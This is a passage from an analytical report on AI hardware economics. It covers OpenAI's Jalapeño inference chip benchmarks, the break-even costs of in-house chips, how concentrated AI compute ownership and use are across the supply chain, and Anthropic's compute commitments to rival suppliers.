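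The choice of Blackwell for comparison probably matters most. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of stacked memory, while Blackwell uses the previous generation. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems also use HBM4 and were already reaching customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" and put Vera Rubin's output per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the Blackwell-based GB200.

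They therefore set OpenAI's results beside the Vera Rubin figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, but about the same number per dollar. Only the Rubin system was using speculative decoding, which Shan and colleagues estimate cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five. They expect Jalapeño to pull ahead on tokens per dollar once it uses the technique too. When OpenAI let the GB300 use speculative decoding on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead over it fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in throughput per watt, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency.

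OpenAI also published much larger throughput ratios, of 54 to 104 times, measured at the highest speed per user that the Nvidia systems could reach. At that speed, a GB300 system serves very few users. On DeepSeek R1 it produced 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, one hundredth of its peak. The ratios are correct, but few operators would choose to run GPUs this way.

OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models answered a set of school mathematics problems as accurately as on Nvidia's chips, but they did not run the full suite. The test used single questions and answers, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step sessions of AI agents, and none of the three models was among the newest. However, the results came from the first version of the silicon, and a revised version with about 25% better performance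 per watt was already being manufactured. The lead over Blackwell looks solid, but most of OpenAI's chips will arrive late in 2027. By then the relevant comparison will be with Rubin, and the cost advantage over Rubin is still a forecast.

### A chip for language models in general

Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a generalised inference chip, rejecting the view in much of the press coverage that it is a chip for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had designed none of the three test models to suit the hardware, and two came from other companies. Its engineers also had Codex port the 1993 video game Doom to the chip as a joke, and the game ran at 36 frames a second.

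OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's advantage grew on its own frontier models, and suggests that the design is better suited to larger workloads. It gave no figures, so the greater advantage could also come partly from a closer fit to those particular models.

If Shan and colleagues are right, most of the gain comes simply from designing the chip for inference, with fast memory, short paths to it and no need to train models. A company can get this benefit without secret models, and a merchant vendor could sell a chip built on the same principles. Jalapeño would presumably find buyers too, although OpenAI has no plans to sell it.

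### From tokens per watt to dollars

Electricity is a small part of the cost of producing tokens, so a chip that produces 1.5 times as many per watt does not make them 1.5 times cheaper. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, with 30% added for cooling and other overheads, a chip that draws 700 watts less saves about $2,550 over four years, while a GB300 costs around $55,000. Efficiency is worth much more where power is capped, because the same site can sell 50% more tokens.

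Against any saving stands the fixed cost of the design: engineers, software licences, the contractor's fees and the first manufacturing run. The number of chips at which the programme pays for itself is

break-even volume = fixed design cost / saving per chip

For illustration, if a chip costs $500 million to design and each unit saves $8,000, the company breaks even at 62,500 units. If the saving doubles, the company needs half as many.

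The price assumptions above come from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), a scenario analysis by a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN. Matsuoka estimates that an in-house chip of Rubin's class would cost its owner $42,000 to $50,000, compared with $58,000 to $78,000 for a merchant chip. The example uses the smallest gap between those ranges, $8,000. This figure is cautious because the in-house estimate already includes several hundred million dollars of design work spread over 100,000 units.

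The formula assumes that the two chips do the same amount of work, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the in-house chip costs $50,000 but does only 90% of the work of a $58,000 merchant chip. It then replaces $52,200 worth of merchant hardware and saves $2,200, so the break-even volume rises to about 227,000 chips. A delay has a similar effect, because merchant chips improve in the meantime.

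OpenAI can expect to reach such volumes. Its next goal, according to Shan and colleagues, is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño, or about 80,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. The ten gigawatts in its contract with Broadcom would be about eight million chips at that wattage, spread over several generations that each need a new design.

### What a new entrant can save

Matsuoka considers a company that has no existing fleet, designs its own chip and builds a new data centre for it. Matsuoka measures cost in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read from memory, reasoning that decode speed depends on memory traffic whichever model is running. A chip's hourly cost is its purchase price, multiplied by 1.5 to cover the surrounding system and spread over four years, plus electricity and 25 cents for operations. Dividing this hourly cost by the petabytes the chip reads in an hour gives the cost per petabyte.

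Weaker software can cancel out an in-house chip's lower price. Matsuoka assumes that merchant chips of this generation achieve 60% of their rated bandwidth and that a company's first chip achieves 45% to 55%, because its software is less mature. An in-house chip bought for $46,000 costs $2.41 an hour and, at 50% of 16 trillion bytes a second, reads 28.8 petabytes in that time. A merchant chip bought for $58,000 costs $2.92 an hour and, at 60% of the same rated bandwidth, reads 34.6 petabytes. Both therefore cost about 8.4 cents per petabyte read, although the in-house chip is a fifth cheaper to buy.

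Matsuoka's own estimate is an expected 8.2 cents, falling to 7.2 cents if the project goes well and rising to at least 10.5 cents if the chip is late or its software is poor. Companies that have finished paying for older chips can supply the same memory traffic for 2.2 to 3.7 cents. By these estimates, an in-house chip can at best eliminate the vendor's profit margin. It does not lower the price of HBM, which makes up 45% to 50% of the cost of the parts and comes from the same three suppliers.

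Matsuoka puts the entrant's chances at 25% for success, 34% for a mediocre result and 41% for a loss. These are personal judgements, not outputs of the model, and they depend heavily on demand. The chance of success is 65% if demand for tokens keeps growing very fast and 2% if the market crashes. The odds improve if a company has enough work of its own to fill the chips, secures memory in advance at a fixed price, or installs its hardware in 2027, when Matsuoka expects new chips to be the best value. Matsuoka gives an entrant with all three advantages a 45% to 50% chance of success. Matsuoka built the model with Anthropic's Claude and had ChatGPT review drafts, and discloses that the analysis covers the prospects of the companies that own both.

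The claim about the vendor's margin is the hardest to reconcile with Jalapeño. It holds if the in-house chip has the same rated memory bandwidth as the merchant chip but uses less of it. Shan and colleagues accept that part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from replacing Nvidia's margin with Broadcom's, which is lower "though still high", but they attribute the rest to the design. If a company's first chip could use 65% of its bandwidth, Matsuoka's own formula would give a cost of 6.4 cents per petabyte, a quarter below the merchant chip's. The evidence so far is mixed. Cost parity with Vera Rubin is close to what Matsuoka predicts for an average project, but Jalapeño reached it without speculative decoding and on its first version of silicon.

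OpenAI also differs somewhat from the entrant in the analysis, because it has an enormous workload of its own and other companies will house its chips.

### Can only giants do this?

Recent experience has weakened the claim that designing a competitive AI chip takes years and large teams of hardware and software engineers. It has done much less to weaken the other reasons many people assume only the largest technology companies can do it, which are that a company must buy enough chips to recover the cost and persuade suppliers to make them.

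OpenAI's development time of nine months is accurate but covers only the work from the first detailed circuit descriptions to tape-out in November 2025. Hiring and planning had begun in mid-2024, about 16 months before tape-out. The first limited deployment was due two and a half years after that start, with volume production to follow. This is still fast, and Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut the typical development time in half. AI doesn't explain all of the speed, since Google needed only 15 months for its first TPU, though that was a far simpler chip. OpenAI also spent heavily, hired a very strong team and had Broadcom's help.

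AI's contribution to the circuits is easier to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its models had redesigned parts of Jalapeño. The work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, which was already old when the chip appeared. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026) reports that one multiplier became about 15% smaller and needed one clock cycle instead of two, and that all such changes together shrank the vector units by about 13% and the matrix units by about 10%. This left room for more computing power on the same piece of silicon. These are useful gains in a design that specialists had already worked on, but they apply to particular units, not the whole chip.

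The chipmakers whose products in-house chips are meant to replace can use the same tools. OpenAI's models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI estimates that this took less than five months, when it would normally take a year. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it has sent for manufacture. AI therefore makes it cheaper to enter the business, but newcomers also have to compete with better chips.

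Software used to be the strongest part of the argument against building a chip, because a new chip starts without any tuned kernels. When OpenAI's engineers decided to run the benchmark, they had no Jalapeño kernels for the form of attention that DeepSeek's models use. Codex wrote them without help from the kernel team. Some of Jalapeño's kernels are about 3,000 lines long and written close to the level of individual machine instructions, and automatic checks test whether they give correct results. A simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5% lets the engineers try ideas without real hardware. Throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks.

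Shan and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's software advantage is "potentially dead". TechInsights is more cautious and still considers immature software Jalapeño's weak point. A benchmark on three models doesn't show that the chip can serve hundreds of millions of people without interruption, and OpenAI was still working on reliability and monitoring after the tests. OpenAI also had an internal version of Codex that outsiders could not use. But coding models are improving quickly and other companies can pay for very good ones, so a lack of kernel engineers is no longer a convincing reason to think a smaller company couldn't use its own chip.

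The evidence on team size comes mainly from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company had no dedicated chip team and no design, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026). By November it had a team of 15 that was using Claude for engineering and design. Its engineers reportedly expect Claude to make the work faster than the usual process at Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) points out that this expectation rests on estimates of how those companies work, not on measured times from comparable projects. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how far along the design is or when production will start.

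Fifteen people can therefore start a chip, but nobody yet knows whether they can finish one. Anthropic is looking for experienced engineers. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* describes a job advertisement for people who have "shipped silicon", at salaries of $320,000 to $485,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs* reports that Anthropic also hired Clive Chan, who by his own account was the second hardware employee in OpenAI's chip programme. Even at the top of the advertised range, 15 salaries come to about $7 million a year, a very small part of a $500 million programme. Anthropic is also a large company, with revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

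The need for volume has changed much less. At $50,000 each, the 62,500 chips in the break-even example cost $3.1 billion before servers and buildings, and they need nearly 80 megawatts of power. If AI halved the design cost, the company would still have to buy more than 31,000 chips, for about $1.6 billion, and keep them busy. A developer that needs only 10,000 accelerators would pay $50,000 per chip for the design alone, which would double the cost of each chip. Renting or buying someone else's hardware is cheaper for that developer. Size doesn't guarantee success either. Shan and colleagues observe that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI and have had less success with them.

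Supply is the hardest obstacle for a newcomer. Each Jalapeño needs six stacks of HBM4 and is made with the same advanced TSMC process as Nvidia's newest chips. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three makers of HBM, have committed their capacity through 2027. Even Nvidia has reportedly tested versions of a coming chip with less memory. Matsuoka expects small buyers to pay more for HBM and receive it later. Matsuoka also estimates that an entrant that hasn't secured its memory has a more than 60% chance of a loss, however good its chip.

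## How concentrated AI compute is, and what in-house chips do to it

If small buyers have trouble getting memory and packaging, computing power is likely to gather in a few large companies. How far it has already done so depends on what one counts:

- Chip sales revenue: the money each company earns by selling accelerators.
- Chips owned: the capacity of the hardware each company has bought.
- Compute used: the capacity that runs each company's own research, training and products, whoever owns the hardware.
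- Inference served: the answers each company generates for users.

Nvidia leads in sales revenue, Google leads in chips owned, and OpenAI probably leads in compute used. Inference served is the hardest to measure, and the available figures cover only parts of it.

### Why sales figures miss in-house chips

Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, cites analyst estimates of 86%. These shares depend heavily on how analysts treat in-house chips. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, it has no chip sale to report. Its payment for the chip appears in the accounts of Broadcom, which orders TPUs from TSMC, so a tally of Nvidia's and AMD's sales leaves it out.

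Adding Broadcom's revenue includes TPUs in the measure, but at a much lower price per chip than Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and received about two million of them, or roughly $6,000 each. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold four million Hopper chips for about $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Google's TPU spending equalled about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year, which was roughly $200 billion. Yet TPUs account for almost a fifth of the computing capacity that chipmakers have sold since 2022. The periods differ and Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, but these differences are too small to explain the gap.

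In-house chips are also harder to count. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it gets, so Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a modeled price per TPU. It bases that price on the cost of the chip's parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, Epoch relies mainly on the company's own statement of how many Trainium2 chips it has deployed.

### Who owns the chips

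According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are the newest ownership figures, because the 2026 data were not final when Epoch AI calculated them.

Google held about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's fleet at around five million H100-equivalents, including almost four million from TPUs (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four relied mostly on Nvidia. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, the largest of the *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips), had about 850,000, and Elon Musk's xAI had 550,000. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

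Epoch AI first published a lower figure for the hyperscalers' share, about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other". Epoch AI (2026) corrected this on 15 April, which cut the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Dividing the same holdings by the smaller total raises the share from two-thirds to about 70%, so the correction explains nearly all of the change. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added an estimate that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The total already included these chips under "Other", so moving them to China doesn't change the hyperscalers' share, but it would raise China's to between 7% and 13%.

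To estimate how many Nvidia chips each company owns, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue, divides it by average prices and allocates it to buyers using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Microsoft, for instance, accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The dataset omits Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips, which Epoch AI says the companies make in far smaller numbers than Google and Amazon make theirs, so the true hyperscaler share is probably a little above 71%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also credits a fleet to the technology company even when outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders hold the chips as collateral.

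Judging by more recent shipments, the totals are already well out of date. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's shipments had half the capacity of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. But Google no longer owns every TPU, so growth in shipments no longer translates directly into growth in its share. Until 2025 Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google. Anthropic then placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom, and Epoch AI expected it to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

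### Who uses them

The developers of the leading models rank quite differently as users than as owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
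| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its AI lab may have had less than OpenAI did. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Google uses part of the rest to select ads and videos.

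The five developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. The rest served recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and work on images, biology and robots.

This share is probably rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling. In a May 2026 illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the two together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their use a third faster than the total grows. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Such growth would eventually have to slow to the pace at which the chip industry can expand, but the illustration shows how quickly use can become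 concentrated even if the two companies own none of the compute.

### Who serves the answers

Developers use only part of their compute for inference. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so a share of compute used can't simply be treated as a share of inference served.

One would also have to decide whether to credit inference to the cloud company or the model's developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on additional compute that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does not credit this compute to OpenAI, because OpenAI neither paid for the hardware nor kept most of the revenue. But when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serve Claude in their clouds, Anthropic pays for the compute and books the revenue, so Epoch AI credits it to Anthropic. The same kind of request on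 the same kind of machine can therefore count towards either company, depending on the contract.

The closest thing to a direct count of each provider's share of AI use comes from OpenRouter, which forwards developers' requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu found that in July 2026 the most-used provider had 19% of the traffic and no other reached 16%. Models from Chinese developers received about two-thirds of it. These figures are good evidence that developers have alternatives. But they are a poor guide to who serves most of the world's answers, because people who open ChatGPT or Gemini don't go through OpenRouter, and its users are unusually willing to switch models.

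### The concentration index

Economists condense market shares into a single number with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 100², or 10,000, when one company has the whole market, and 1,000 when ten companies have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

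For chip owners, Epoch AI's figures give Google 25% and Meta 11.5%, which leaves 34.5 points of the 71 for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Its estimates of who buys Nvidia's chips, together with Amazon's Trainium fleet, suggest a split of roughly 17.5, 12 and 5. The five largest owners then contribute

25² + 17.5² + 12² + 11.5² + 5² ≈ 1,230

The split is approximate, but this makes little difference to the index, since three equal shares would give 1,154. If no other owner is bigger than CoreWeave, which has about 4.3%, the remaining 29% of the market adds at most 29 × 4.3, or about 125 points. The index for owners is therefore between about 1,230 and 1,360, roughly that of a market with seven or eight equal companies and well below the threshold.

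How concentrated compute use is depends almost entirely on how the market is defined. If the market is all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the five developers in the table contribute only about 330 points to the index. If it is only the compute those five use, the index is 2,220. The narrow definition is better for judging who can build a leading model today. The wide one accounts for companies that can move chips from other work to training language models. Meta began doing this on a large scale in late 2025 with chips it had used to recommend videos.

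Akimitsu also warns against inferring power directly from concentration, since an efficient company can win a large share by offering a better product. Power depends on whether customers have alternatives, and they have far fewer in the supply chain.

### Concentration along the supply chain

The table's figures for cloud services, memory, packaging and lithography come from Akimitsu. The others follow from the shares that Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware report.

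| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI chips | Google, 25% | about 1,230 |
| Cloud services, by revenue | Three largest, 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest maker, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Co-design of custom chips | Broadcom and Marvell, 95% | at least 4,500 |
| Accelerator design, by capacity sold | Nvidia, about 65% | about 4,600 |
| Advanced foundry work | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 |
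| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

The figure for accelerator design is based on Nvidia's share of about 65% (13 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025) and Google's 19%. The figure for co-design is a minimum, because it is calculated as if Broadcom and Marvell were the same size. Broadcom is much larger. It earned $8.4 billion from AI chips and networking in the quarter that ended in February 2026, while Marvell expected at most $11 billion from custom AI chips in the whole year.

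The index also leaves out the fact that one co-design contractor, Broadcom, serves direct competitors. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* relays the Broadcom chief executive's statement that shipments of Google's TPUs, Anthropic's TPUs and the custom chips of OpenAI and Meta were all increasing. Broadcom has also begun to help with financing. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a partnership with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. A fault in Broadcom's technology, or a decision about which customer to serve first, could affect several in-house programmes at once.

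A concentrated supplier can do harm by raising its price or by failing to deliver. Akimitsu separates the two with the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ%. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise hardly matters, so the danger is losing the supply. Price matters more for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). (Matsuoka's lower figure of 45% to 50% is for a chip of Rubin's class.) At Epoch AI's figure, a 10% rise in the price of HBM would add 6% or 7% to the cost of the components, whether the chip is Google's or Nvidia's.

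### Do in-house chips spread power or gather it?

The argument that they spread it has three premises:

1. Nvidia's dominance lets it set prices and decide who gets scarce chips.
2. In-house chips take part of the market from Nvidia.
3. That part goes to several companies, which make their chips available to others.

The opposing argument is that they gather it:

1. Only companies with enormous workloads can justify the cost of a design.
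2. Those companies already have the chips, the data centres, the customers and often the leading models.
3. They keep most of their in-house chips, whereas Nvidia sells to everyone.

Nvidia's shares of sales and of capacity sold both support the claim that it dominates, but in-house chips appear to have reduced concentration. If Google had bought Nvidia GPUs with the same capacity as its TPUs, Nvidia's share of capacity would be 84% instead of 65%, and the concentration index for accelerator design would be about 7,100 instead of 4,600. Concentration may fall further, since Tom's Hardware cites projections that shipments of custom AI chips will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for merchant GPUs.

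So far, though, Nvidia has lost market share without losing sales. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier. Epoch AI quotes an industry analyst who says Google has to install large numbers of GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs. Any pressure on Nvidia's prices may help the largest buyers most, since they are the ones that can threaten to switch. Hyperscalers already pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia's servers than neoclouds do.

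The ownership figures support the argument that in-house chips concentrate compute. The five hyperscalers own around 60% of the Nvidia capacity sold since 2022, but until the end of 2025 they owned all the TPUs and Trainium chips. Most of the other Nvidia chips went to neoclouds, AI developers such as xAI, and projects that national governments promote. Nvidia encourages this by investing in neoclouds, partly to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. A weaker Nvidia could therefore mean weaker independent cloud companies, which people who argue that in-house chips spread compute tend to overlook.

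The effect of TPUs on the concentration of ownership depends on what would have happened without them. If Google had bought the same capacity from Nvidia, ownership would be the same as it is now. But packaging and memory were scarce, and Nvidia could have used the TPUs' share of them to make GPUs of equal capacity for its usual mix of buyers. In that case, the five hyperscalers would own about 63% of the world's compute instead of 71%, and the index for owners would be around 950. The actual effect is probably between these two cases, since Google would have bid hard for the extra GPUs. In-house chips have thus made ownership somewhat more concentrated, but by less than they have reduced concentration in chip design.

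In-house chips are only part of the reason the hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose after early 2024. The large cloud companies, not counting Meta, also bought a growing share of Nvidia's output. They accounted for about 45% of its data-centre revenue in mid-2024 and about 50% a year later.

The figures for compute use complicate both arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025 but owned almost none, so the companies that benefit most from a chip are not always its owners. OpenAI is also an exception to the claim that chip designers already have fleets and data centres, but it does have the models and about a billion users. A successful Jalapeño chip would strengthen a company that already leads in use. Counting owners overstates how concentrated control is if companies that rent compute can rely on their contracts, while counting users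 understates it if owners can cut them off.

Selling chips outright could spread ownership of AI compute more than renting them out does. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting about 600,000 through Google's cloud. Only the purchased chips add a new large owner. But a company that buys 400,000 accelerators is already large. If sales on this scale become common, compute may be spread among ten or fifteen very large companies instead of five. That would be a real change, but the market would still be far from open to everyone.

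### One queue for both kinds of chip

Under either argument, Nvidia's GPUs and the main US in-house chips still depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025. With so little left over, one designer could expand quickly only by taking supply from another.

Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, before TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory became the main constraint during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, another advantage of their size.

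The processors themselves were easier to get. The four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and computers for more. They will have less room to do this as AI chips make up a larger share of TSMC's most advanced production.

A company can avoid part of the queue for chipmaking capacity by using another foundry. Tesla, for example, has a $16.5 billion agreement for Samsung to make its AI6 inference chip. Samsung is also one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so a company that used both Samsung's foundry and its memory for an accelerator would depend less on TSMC but more on Samsung.

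## When a developer depends on a rival's chips

At the end of 2025, Anthropic used more than a million H100-equivalents and owned almost none of them. Most belonged to Google and Amazon, which design many of the chips Claude runs on and also sell their own language models. The risk to Anthropic depends on the terms on which a chip owner supplies its rivals, and on what the owner would gain by supplying them less.

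### How the TPU became a product

Only Google used the TPU for its first few years. In 2018 Google began renting it through its cloud, so customers could run their own models on the chips while Google kept control of the machines. Smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack later began running TPUs in their own data centres.

Google started selling TPU hardware to customers in 2026. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling TPUs to AI labs, financial firms and supercomputing users. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the first chips reached customers' data centres in the second quarter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, booked a small amount of revenue from them and expected more in 2027. By the third quarter, Alphabet was calling TPU sales a meaningful contributor to the growth of its cloud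 business, whose revenue had risen 103% in a year to $30.7 billion. It gave no separate figure for TPUs.

In October 2026 three large technology companies moved towards Google's TPU within about a week. Meta designs its own chips and buys Nvidia's by the million, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* that it was now also using TPUs to serve models in production. Oracle announced that it would offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, which will be the first time a rival cloud has done so (Hale, 2026, *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*). Oracle is buying the chips and will rent them to large customers it shares with Google.

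The third company was OpenAI, which reportedly plans to buy TPUs. Parekh (2026), in *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, cites a job advertisement for an engineer to lead the tuning of OpenAI's best models for training and inference on TPUs. That suggests a serious project, but the financial terms are unknown. OpenAI rented TPUs in 2025, signed a new deal with Nvidia soon afterwards, and then said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia servers at about $600 billion through 2030. The TPU plan could therefore be partly a bargaining move, as Jalapeño is.

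A customer that buys TPUs no longer needs Google to run them, but Google still decides how many to sell. Pichai told investors in July that sales would depend on what Google needs for its own models: "Our first priority is making sure we are allocating what we need". Google still keeps most TPUs, either for its own work or to rent out.

### Jalapeño and Trainium

OpenAI has taken the opposite course with Jalapeño and is keeping the chips for itself, as Google did at first with the TPU. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Axios that the company needs too many of them to foresee selling any. A second generation is well into development and OpenAI has begun planning a third, so this policy could outlast the first chip. But Ho's reason would no longer apply if OpenAI ever had chips to spare.

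Amazon is between the two. It rents Trainium chips to companies whose models compete directly with its own, and plans to offer customers the chips outside its cloud at the end of 2027, about a year and a half after Google's first deliveries. Its largest known Trainium customer is Anthropic. According to the investment firm inter.capital, Anthropic made an agreement in April 2026 for up to five gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity. In the same month, Anthropic made an agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, to be delivered from 2027 to 2031.

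### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In October 2026 Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, which required it to publish its main contracts and risks. It filed these in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The table lists the compute commitments in that first version, as reported by Parekh, Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* and Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

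| Supplier | Amount | Period | For TPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Share not disclosed |
| Broadcom, leases of TPU systems | $161.2 billion | Five years | Yes |
| Google and other providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | No |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To mid-2033 | No |
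| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | No, Nvidia GPUs |
| Others, including Nscale and Lambda | About $85 billion | Various | Not disclosed |

Of the nearly $800 billion total, only the leases and the later capacity are definitely for TPUs. Together they come to between $286 billion and $311 billion, just under 40% of the total. The common statement that Anthropic has bet $400 billion on TPUs is based on all of the first three rows, which add up to between $401 billion and $426 billion, a little over half of the total. But Anthropic can also rent Nvidia GPUs from Google Cloud, and it has not disclosed how it will divide its spending there between TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

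The total is also not a debt. Zinner points out that it mixes minimum payments with agreements that either side can cancel and an estimate that depends on future deliveries. Press reports on the same document therefore give very different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives $800 billion, and Kahn gives $750 billion. The gap between Downing's and Kahn's totals is about the size of a disagreement over the leases, which Forlini puts at $125.2 billion without interest. Interest may account for the other $36 billion.

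Anthropic has since raised the figures. An amended filing of 2 November put Google's minimum at $121.3 billion and all purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). About $213.8 billion of that total is subject to termination rights or unmet conditions, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) by the investment firm AdValorem. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither total appears to include the estimate for later TPU capacity. Adding it brings Anthropic's plans to more than $1 trillion, with about 40% linked to Google's chips, assuming the leases have not changed.

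For now, Anthropic can pay what it owes. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But its customers have committed to pay it much less than it owes. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

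Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy from it and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors in a filing that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has done either. But the two risks correspond to the main advantages of supplying a rival, which are control over capacity and knowledge of how much the rival needs.

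### Lock-in and hold-up
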